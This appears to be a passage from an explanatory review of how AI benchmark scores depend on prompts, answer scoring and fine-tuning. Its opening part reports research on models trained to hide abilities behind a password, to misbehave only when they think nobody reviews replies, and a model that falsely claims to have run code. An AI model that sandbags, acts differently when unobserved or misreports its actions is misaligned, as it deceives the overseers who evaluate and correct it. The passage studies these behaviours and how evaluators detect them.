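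Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, added a direct comparison with models that had no hidden behaviour. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody was reviewing the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about clear dangers. Each version had a control trained on the same user messages to always behave well. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the five models from their controls.

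The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but updated only a random fraction of the parameters. When they updated 5%, all five models with a hidden behaviour learned it more readily than their controls. When they updated too few parameters, neither these models nor their controls learned anything, and when they updated too many, the controls learned the behaviour too and the difference disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning, which allows the most change, is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model already had a behaviour.

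These are tendencies rather than abilities, since the controls could have left out a warning but didn't. Kane and colleagues also give no rate of false alarms or misses, so their method can't yet be used to certify that an ability is absent. But its logic also applies to abilities, and an older experiment used it on one. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned small models until they could no longer write stories with a plot twist, then trained them to do it again. These models needed far fewer examples than a control model, which suggests that the first round of training had mostly hidden the ability.

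Taylor and colleagues ran the same check on models that had never been locked. Fine-tuning on the single demonstration that unlocked every locked model sometimes raised these models' scores too, so a rise after fine-tuning doesn't prove that someone hid an ability. It also doesn't prove that the demonstration taught the model a new ability, because one demonstration can't teach a 70-billion-parameter model very much. The never-locked models may have had elicitation gaps too. Some had also been trained into distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the demonstration might have corrected.

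### Is a locked model like a badly prompted one?

Most low scores on new benchmarks result from an unclear prompt or a mismatched format rather than a password that hides the model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results are less informative about these failures than about deliberate underperformance, and there are good reasons to agree.

The locked models had just been trained to give excellent answers to exactly this kind of problem, so fine-tuning only had to make those answers appear without the password. An ordinary model's usual answers may be further from good ones, and eliciting good ones could take many more demonstrations. An ability learned and locked in a late round of fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to unlock. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. These models needed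 two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the total was still small.

A clearer prompt, by contrast, probably has a better chance of working on an ordinary model than on a locked one, because a locked model has learned to answer badly unless the prompt contains the password.

In a variation closer to everyday use, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with the language and notation of the problem. The model solved maths problems well when they were in English with standard mathematical notation, but imitated a weak model when they were in Spanish with plain-text symbols. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to fix this. People who run a benchmark in an unfamiliar format could easily encounter a similar weakness, although this one was deliberate.

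Models that nobody locked also show signs of hidden performance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several wordings of the same questions and found that they answered some questions correctly in at least one paraphrase despite getting the original wording wrong. The difference was largest for models of middling accuracy and smaller for the strongest. Some of it must be luck, since more attempts give more chances to guess correctly, but the pattern is consistent with models having knowledge they don't always produce.

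Kane and colleagues also tested an unmodified model, Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Their ordinary test prompts did not trigger this behaviour, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters in a LoRA add-on, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score when they trained the whole add-on. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had not found. At least some natural hidden behaviours therefore respond to light fine-tuning much as the artificial ones do.

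None of these experiments tests for a gap caused by the harness. Password-locking a model doesn't reproduce, for example, the discarded reasoning that held back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from better tools or a better harness.

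## Experiments that change only the prompt or answer format

Experimenters can keep the model and the questions fixed, change only the prompt or the way they read the answer, and measure how much the score changes. They can do this with ordinary models, which have no password that brings out everything they can do.

### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in from the air, and the options are A. oxygen, B. carbon dioxide, C. nitrogen and D. helium. The evaluator can have a program search the model's written reply for the letter of an option. A strict program would accept "B" but mark "Plants take in carbon dioxide" wrong because it finds no letter there. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts unreadable replies as wrong on purpose, because dropping them would reduce the number of questions the model has to answer.

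The evaluator can also score a multiple-choice question without having the model write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate how likely each option is to follow the prompt and take the most likely one as the model's answer. Sometimes the prompt lists the options, and the program compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. In a *cloze* test, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the program compares the probabilities of each option's full text.

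A cloze test puts long options at a disadvantage because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number. Suppose "oxygen" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. The product for carbon dioxide is 0.18, so oxygen scores higher. Evaluators therefore often average the log-probabilities per token, which gives carbon dioxide the higher score, equivalent to 0.42 per token. Even then, a common phrase may score higher than a rarer one just because it is common.

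*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores answers by likelihood because there is no text to misread and the result is the same every time. But the model can't write out any working, and many companies don't reveal the probabilities of their hosted models. Scoring by likelihood also measures something slightly different from scoring written answers. As *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) points out, a model that writes its answer has to turn its preference into the kind of reply the prompt asks for.

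Either method can fail badly if it doesn't fit the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on the same MMLU questions in four ways. Three of them gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, including a likelihood test with five solved examples in the prompt. The fourth put the question inside a *chat template*, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's, and compared the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the reply. It gave a score of 21.1%, no better than guessing. A chat-tuned model often opens with words such as "The answer is", so the probability of a letter in that position may have little to do with which option the model would choose.

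A mismatch can also reverse a comparison. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports these scores on one of them:

| Model | Likelihood | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2 | 85.9 |

Gemma leads by 27 points if the evaluator uses likelihoods and trails by 40 if the models write their answers. With the better method for each model, their scores are almost level.

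### Twenty-six versions of the same test

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the largest swings. It covers 12 open chat-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 3,679 questions from four standard multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. Every model answered every question in 26 configurations. The model wrote its answer in 24 of these, which combined four prompt formats (letters with full stops, letters in brackets, digits, and a longer instruction) with six orders of the options. The other two were cloze tests with slightly different wording.

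Gemma4-31b scored 88.0% in Parupudi's reference configuration, which uses letters and the original order. Its scores across all 26 configurations ranged from 30.6% to 88.6%.

The paper doesn't state which configuration gave the 30.6%, but its tables strongly suggest it was a cloze test. With the options in their original order, gemma4-31b answered the same 41% of questions correctly in all four written formats, so it scored at least 41% in each. It scored at least 74% in every configuration with letters. In the cloze tests it fell to ninth and tenth place, and Parupudi confirms that likelihood scoring produced the lowest score of any model in the study.

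These cloze tests are a poor way to elicit a chat-tuned model. They omit the options and solved examples, and they score the bare text of an answer even though the model has learned to reply in conversation. Parupudi includes them because likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation code, and accepts that a reader who rejects it for chat models would see a smaller effect. The 31% is therefore a realistic example of what an evaluator could publish by accident, but it is very weak evidence of what gemma4-31b knows.

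Scores still vary widely when the cloze tests are excluded. With digits instead of letters, and the options in one particular order, gemma4-31b scored at most 52%. Changing the labels seems unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of the answers. Some replies may have been unreadable because the models could write only eight tokens. A reply that began with a phrase such as "The correct answer to this question is" would run out of space before reaching the digit. The paper also mentions no chat template, so the models may have received the questions in an unfamiliar form.

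The programs that extract the answers could also make mistakes. The one that extracts letter answers capitalises the reply and then looks for A, B, C or D standing alone, so it would record "This is a hard question" as answer A. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work, so the cause of the drop remains uncertain.

### How many winners are there?

Parupudi reports that four of the 12 models come first in at least one configuration, so the choice of harness determines which model wins. Two of the four, Llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, are weak examples because each wins only one cloze test, by one and three questions respectively out of 3,679. The other two have solid wins. Gemma4-31b leads in 16 configurations, by a median of 181.5 questions, and qwen3-14b leads in eight, by a median of 98.5.

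Six of qwen3-14b's eight wins are with digits, where it scores only 60% to 63%. It scores 80.4% in its best configuration, compared with 88.6% for gemma4-31b in its best configuration.

Across the whole list, giving each of the 12 models its best configuration reverses only three of the 66 pairs relative to the reference ranking, while a typical single configuration reverses about 19. With 3,679 questions, the winner's curse has little effect here. The models' order thus looks fairly stable once each has a format that suits it.

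Parupudi concludes, more pessimistically, that the data don't show the order of neighbouring models. This conclusion rests on the questions that each model in a pair answers consistently, either right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Neighbours tie almost perfectly on these questions. But a model will get a question right in every configuration, including one that halves its score, only if the question is very easy for it. It will get a question wrong all 26 times, without one lucky guess, only if the question is very hard for it. Two models of clearly different ability could also tie on such questions.

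In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from likelihood scoring and rigid matching, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* gives an example of how prompts and rigid matching interact, using a cybersecurity test that reads only the final answer line of a reply. Switching between a plain prompt, four solved examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning moved the scores of ten models by up to 40 points, with a median of 7. In such cases, fixing the grader may be easier than finding a better prompt.

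### How prompt optimisation works

Prompt optimisation automates the search for a better prompt. The methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly this procedure:

1. The evaluator sets some items aside for the final test and divides the rest, the practice items, into training and validation items.
2. The model attempts some training items with a simple starting prompt, and a program marks the answers.
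3. The optimiser proposes new prompts. It may add some of the model's own successful answers as solved examples, or have a second model read the failures and rewrite the instructions.
4. The program scores each new prompt on the validation items and keeps the best. Steps 2 to 4 may repeat until the budget runs out.
5. The model answers the test items with the winning prompt.

Keeping the test items out of the search protects the final score from the winner's curse.

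*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. Tom starts with 50 trees, plants ten and cuts down two every year for ten years, and then loses 30% of his trees. The model correctly worked out that 91 were left, but ended its reply by saying that Tom had 91 trees left after 10 years. The grader takes the last number in the reply, so it extracted 10 as the answer. When the optimiser rewrote the instructions to tell the model to highlight its final answer at the end, the model ended with 91 and was marked correct.

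The optimised prompt raised this model's GSM8K score from 81.3% to 93.0%. The paper doesn't report how much of this gain came from similar format repairs.

### Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much optimisation adds to simpler changes. They started from the scores of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework from Stanford, which they ran with one fixed prompt per benchmark and no request for reasoning. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3 4B, on seven benchmarks in maths, science, general reasoning and medicine. These are the average scores:

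| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5 |
| The same instructions in a more structured layout | 61.4 |
| Structured layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 |
| Prompts from two optimisers | 66.3 |

Both optimisers include a request for step-by-step reasoning in their prompts. BFRS tries random sets of up to three solved examples. MIPROv2 also rewrites the instructions and uses the results so far to choose which combination to try next. Neither improved much on a plain request for reasoning, although their prompts added about 1,800 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the plain request.

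The paper reports an average gain of 6 percentage points. This figure compares the standard prompt with the prompt that scored best for each model on the test items, and choosing prompts by their test scores slightly inflates the gain. Asking for reasoning in the new layout gives a gain of 5.7 points without that selection. Replies were limited to about 200 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

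The gains were unequal. Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, while o3 Mini, which reasons without being told to, gained only 2.3. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model has to calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, the unequal gains changed the comparison:

| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 |

The 13-point lead disappears. Claude now leads by 0.6 points, which is well within the margin of error, so the two models seem about equal on this test.

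Aali and colleagues report that the ranking changes on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are slight. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini leads Claude by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trails it by 2.2 with the best prompts, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The change on GSM8K is more convincing. GPT-4o rises from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtakes Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stays at 84%.

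Optimisation sometimes lowered accuracy. With MIPROv2's prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 64.7% with the standard prompt and 68.5% with a plain request for reasoning. The optimiser had only 35 validation questions for this benchmark. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error on 35 questions is about 8 points, so a bad prompt could easily beat a good one by luck. Evaluators would face the same problem on a new benchmark with few practice items.

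### Does the ranking survive optimisation?

Sadjoli and colleagues optimised the prompt separately for each of five models from 2024, whose names they withheld for confidentiality. Their eight datasets were GSM8K, the science test OpenbookQA, five MMLU subjects, and five sets of business tasks from the software company SAP, such as answering questions about products and extracting data from delivery notes. These are the GSM8K scores before and after they optimised the instructions:

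| Model | Default prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

To summarise how much a ranking changes, they use *Kendall's tau*. It compares the models two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / number of pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five models make ten pairs. In the table, five pairs keep their order, four reverse, and one pair, D and E, starts out tied. Subtracting the reversed pairs from those that keep their order and dividing by ten gives 0.1, which the usual correction for ties changes to 0.105.

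Over the eight datasets, tau ranges from −0.40 to 0.95 and averages 0.23. When the researchers optimised both the instructions and the solved examples, which they did only on the three public datasets, tau averaged 0.36. Choosing a model by its default-prompt score would therefore often have meant picking the wrong one for use with an optimised prompt. On GSM8K, B did best with the default prompt, but D, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, did best after optimisation.

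But tau does not separate real changes in ranking from reshuffling among nearly tied models. The GSM8K test had 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±4.4 points around a score of 81%, and all five default scores lie within 4.4 points of one another. The default ranking may have been largely luck, in which case even perfect optimisation could not have preserved it. Model D's gain of nearly 12 points is harder to explain by luck.

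Some of the business tests were smaller still. On one with 74 test items, model C fell from first place to last, though its score dropped by only 3.4 points. Another dataset had 56 items. The researchers used 47 for training and 7 for validation, then tested on all 56, so almost every test item had already been used in the optimisation. They also ran each optimisation only once. The average of 0.23 probably overstates how much prompts matter to the ranking, but the study provides no way to calculate by how much.

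A few changes are far too large for any of these explanations to account for. Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1% on the delivery notes, where at least some of its earlier results had been empty. On OpenbookQA, model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8%. It had already scored 97.4% with solved examples and no optimisation, so it could evidently answer the science questions but needed a prompt that showed what an answer should look like.

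### Where better prompts help little

In October 2026, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues tried six prompt optimisers on eight newer models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. The models received a chess position as text with a list of the legal moves, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. The starting prompt was one sentence asking for the best move. The researchers used 559 puzzles to optimise the prompts and another 559 to test the resulting prompts, and repeated each optimisation three times.

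Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.57 points from 26.3% to 33.9%. The best gains for the other three were about 2 points each. The researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. An optimiser changed the prompt in 43 comparisons, so about two would look significant by chance if optimisation did nothing, but 14 were significant. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be just luck, though it is small for most models.

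An optimised prompt can also be worse than the original. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 31.7% to 23.2% when one optimiser added solved examples, and no optimiser raised the model's average. An evaluator who runs an optimiser should also test the original prompt and keep it if it scores higher.

These modest effects still changed the ranking. Flash Lite began more than 5 points behind both Luna and Muse Spark 1.2. With the best prompt for each model, it led Luna by about 2 points and Muse by about 1, though the lead over Muse is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

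Lesort and colleagues then gave each model the prompts they had optimised for the others. Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, so an evaluator who optimises a prompt on one model and uses it for all of them may make the comparison less fair. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with a prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a much weaker player, but only 16.3% with the best prompt that six optimisers had found for DeepSeek itself. This shows that even a thorough search can leave an elicitation gap.

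### Tuning the prompt for one model only

In all these comparisons, the researchers tried the same methods on every model. On a public leaderboard, each developer may tune only its own model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied how this could affect a ranking of *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search for similar texts. Newer embedding models also take an instruction, and the MTEB leaderboard lets developers choose it.

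Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six small open models on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each dataset. With the default prompts, bge-large ranked fifth. It rose to third when it got its best prompt on each dataset and the other models kept their defaults. Its developer could have chosen those prompts without breaking any rule.

They also gave one model its best prompts and all the others their worst. Any of the six could then come first, even bge-small, which was last with the default prompts. This could happen in a company's launch announcement if the company also chooses its rivals' prompts, but not on MTEB, where developers control only their own entries. Both experiments chose the best prompts by their test scores, so some of the movement is due to chance.

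Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend running every model with many prompts and reporting the spread of its scores, so that readers can see whether a published score is typical of the model or comes from an unusually good prompt. For most of the six models, the published scores tended to be above the median for reasonable prompts. But some of the bge models' scores were far below it, so the default prompts had made those models look worse than they were.

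## Experiments that change or equalise fine-tuning

Unlike a better prompt, training changes the model itself. Developers train their models on very different material, so one model can have had more training than another on the kind of test a benchmark uses.

Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 70% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test. Model A has trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions and always picks the right letter when it has learned the answer. Model B has trained mostly to continue ordinary text and picks the right letter for only half of the answers it has learned. Both pick a letter at random on the remaining questions. A scores 77.5% and B about 51%, though both have learned the same number of answers. Fine-tuning both models on multiple-choice questions from another test might let B catch up.

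### Practising the task without seeing the questions

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this kind of practice *training on the test task*. It differs from contamination, where the test questions get into the training data. A model that has practised the format should do as well on fresh questions as on the original ones, while one that has memorised the originals may do badly on fresh ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider contamination a violation of the rules, but training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

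Some developers add instructions and model replies to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tested different mixtures of text and used benchmark scores to choose between them, which can favour text that resembles the benchmarks even if nobody adds any on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. A program rates documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text.

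A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still train a model on the same kind of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check guards against contamination, but it isn't meant to remove training tasks of the same type as the benchmark's.

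### Newer and older models after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They split them into models trained before and after November 2023, because developers began to describe these practices in their reports at about that time. To separate the effect of a model's age from the computing power used to pretrain it, they fitted this formula:

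accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is pretraining computation, and c is the point on the log scale where models start to do better than guessing. Accuracy rises at the rate α beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

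The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not just brought every model to the same maximum score.

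The fine-tuning settings might have suited the older models better, so the researchers searched for the best learning rate (which controls how strongly each example changes the model) for the newer models only. The difference on MMLU was still just half a point.

They also deliberately created an unfair advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the task data, the difference fell to 0.6 points. The method can therefore remove a lead known to come only from extra fine-tuning.

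Equal fine-tuning also removed much of the apparent progress since November 2023. The researchers plotted the best accuracy reached with each amount of pretraining computation, with and without the newer models, and measured the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning shrank this area to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia had scored no better than guessing, but after fine-tuning all three model families followed much the same trend. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16.

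This method measures progress per unit of pretraining computation, and newer models can be better in ways it doesn't capture. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B for similar pretraining computation, but is much smaller and therefore cheaper to run. The method also assumes that every model is fine-tuned for the task until more training would make little difference. Otherwise, models that had already been trained for it would still be ahead.

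Lack of practice can also make an ability seem absent. The older models scored above chance on MMLU only once pretraining compute reached about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they scored above chance from about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M. An evaluator who tested only the small models, without this fine-tuning, would have concluded that they knew almost nothing the benchmark covers.

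It is less clear for maths than for MMLU whether the fine-tuning revealed this ability or taught it. Wang and Heckel (2026) note in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU itself tests general knowledge. Those questions can't have taught the models many of the facts they needed. But 600,000 maths problems could well have taught a weak model some maths.

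### Did the newer models know more?

The newer models might have led on MMLU because they had memorised its questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned to ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually run both as cloze tests, which don't list the options. The researchers also ran them as multiple-choice tests with letters, and ran MMLU as a cloze test. These are the differences between newer and older models with the same pretraining computation, in points:

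| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | under 1 | 7 | under 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | under 1 | 12 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Only the differences in the multiple-choice column are statistically significant. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should also have done somewhat better on the cloze tests. They seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also found that the two skills develop separately. In the training run it studied, the model became competent at completing facts after 70,000 steps, but at answering multiple-choice questions about them only after 99,000.

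Keeping a benchmark's questions secret, or using a new benchmark, doesn't solve this problem, because the multiple-choice format is still familiar to models. The maintainers of a popular leaderboard chose GPQA partly because access to its questions is restricted, and MuSR, a reasoning test, partly because it was too recent for models to have trained on it. Newer models still led by about 1.5 points on each, and equal fine-tuning removed nearly all of that lead.

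Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead less when the practice material was less like the test. On MMLU-Pro, the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut it to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. On the hardest MATH problems, the lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points. The remaining lead could come from poorly matched practice material or from newer models really being better, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

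### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal fine-tuning into a general procedure:

1. Choose a benchmark that comes with training questions as well as test questions, and set some aside for validation.
2. Fine-tune each model on the training questions for five passes, trying three learning rates.
3. Keep the version that does best on the validation questions.
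4. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

The experiment covered 24 benchmarks and 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice and tested areas such as language, common sense, science, maths and medicine. To save memory, the researchers trained LoRA adapters instead of all the parameters.

Nobody knows the true ranking of these models, so the researchers measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed. Kendall's tau, averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with train-before-test. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed on the order of a pair of models 12% of the time on average, down from 24%. Agreement improved most for NQ-Open, where models write short factual answers. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose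 from 0.23 to 0.74.

Better agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right. If one model is better at maths and another at language, their order should depend on the benchmark, and fine-tuning could make the rankings agree by hiding that difference. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that this didn't happen. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this test before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78, so the fine-tuned scores reflect something the base models already had. For chat-tuned models the average was only 0.51, probably because chat tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores.

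The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and it is fairly easy to agree that a model 200 times larger is better. Agreement would probably be lower among the leading models of 2026, which are much closer together. Neither study tested such models.

### Practising on the test itself, without the answers

Many new benchmarks have no training questions, and if evaluators borrow some from elsewhere, a model's score can depend on which dataset they choose. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points.

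In March 2026 they proposed a version of train-before-test that needs only one example with a known answer. It has two stages, both using reinforcement learning. In the first, the model repeatedly attempts the single example, and training reinforces the correct attempts. This mainly teaches the model what an answer should look like.

The second stage trains the model on the test questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and the training treats the most common answer as correct. If 20 of 32 attempts at a problem give 12, the training rewards those 20 attempts. This works if the most common answer is usually right.

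The first stage can be essential. On a benchmark where models diagnose patients from their records, Wang and Heckel trained a small Qwen model with the second stage alone. It learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. This earned the reward because the replies agreed almost perfectly, but accuracy was only 25%.

To check whether training on the test questions without their answers gives models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel trained several models on 250 of the MATH problems and tested them on the other 250. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not just adapted to the particular questions they practised on. Varying the single example with an answer changed the score by less than a point. In their comparison, a full evaluation took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary one, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large dataset.

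They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reasoning models that other researchers had made from it. In published results, the reasoning models led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the same two stages, the average lead almost vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the answers of a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may be too strong. Many of the reasoning models had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, so the experiment gave the base model a short round of much the same training. This was enough for the base model to catch up, but anyone who downloads it and doesn't train it further still gets the weaker model.

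The medical benchmark is closer to a new test, because it has no training set and making one would require doctors to label cases. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% as released and 42.3% after the two stages, while MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Testing the models only as released would have missed these elicitation gaps of at least about 20 and 17 points.

No one has shown that the method works on the long tasks that many current benchmarks use. Wang and Heckel say it doesn't suit code generation, where two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote means little. They also tested only the version of the medical benchmark that gives the model all the information at once, not the one where it has to request examinations and laboratory results.

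### How much OpenAI's own training added to GPT-4

An older experiment did include long tasks. In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported results for several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering hard questions and a little hacking. METR compared the base model with versions that had gone through OpenAI's *post-training*, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

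In a simple harness that let the model run commands and Python code, the base model solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 version solved 30% (±6 points). That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

METR then made its own attempt to improve the result by changing the message format, adding tools, and training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a model already well trained for this kind of work isn't easy to improve dramatically, though it still expected considerable room for improvement.

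METR gave several reasons these gains might be overestimated. It had picked tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between its agents, and had kept some groups of tasks only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent solved at least some of them. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompting might have narrowed the 25-point difference.

It also gave reasons why they might be too low. OpenAI had probably not concentrated on dangerous tasks, so easier gains could remain in those areas. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed a limited kind of training, and it had not tried obvious methods such as training the model on human demonstrations. METR had also designed its improvements mostly for GPT-4, so its comparison with GPT-3.5 may have overestimated the difference between the two models and made the gains from elicitation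 look small by comparison.

This is a historical result about one model family, and the 8-point gain from better harnesses is a poor guide to other tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had also gone through extensive post-training, yet its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled its memory. The larger result, that a base model's score is weak evidence of what the model can do after its developer finishes training it, has held up better.

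### Potential or the model as released?

Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's *potential*, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents needs to know this. The model with the best score as released may lead only because it had more training relevant to the test, and the company's fine-tuning would remove that advantage.

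Most people use a model as released, without fine-tuning it, and they benefit if its developer has trained it for their kind of task. If a test first gives every rival model the same training, the rivals' scores reflect work that nobody will do for these users. The as-released score is the right one for them, provided that the benchmark resembles what they want done. For example, skill at picking one of four answer letters is of little use to someone who asks open questions.

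Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. The analogy suits a contest to find the best runner better than it suits a buyer's choice, because a buyer who needs someone to run at altitude tomorrow should hire the runner who has already trained there.

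How much fine-tuning matters in a safety evaluation depends on who can train the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, so an evaluator who tests only the released version may badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it. If the developer keeps the parameters private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, the released model with a good prompt and harness is closer to what an attacker can use, unless someone steals the parameters.

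The paper presents train-before-test as a complement to ordinary testing, but in another version of the abstract Zhang and colleagues recommend making it a default part of benchmarking. That is hard at present because they required at least 1,000 training questions per benchmark, which many new benchmarks don't have. Their evidence also comes mostly from short multiple-choice tests. Where train-before-test is possible, publishing scores from both methods would be more useful than choosing one, because the difference shows how much a model gains from the added training.

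### When a model cannot be fine-tuned

Some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models, which also rules out Wang and Heckel's method, since it changes the model's parameters. The simplest substitute is to put solved examples in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues included five examples per question, average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. This makes it worth doing, but much of the effect of unequal practice remains.

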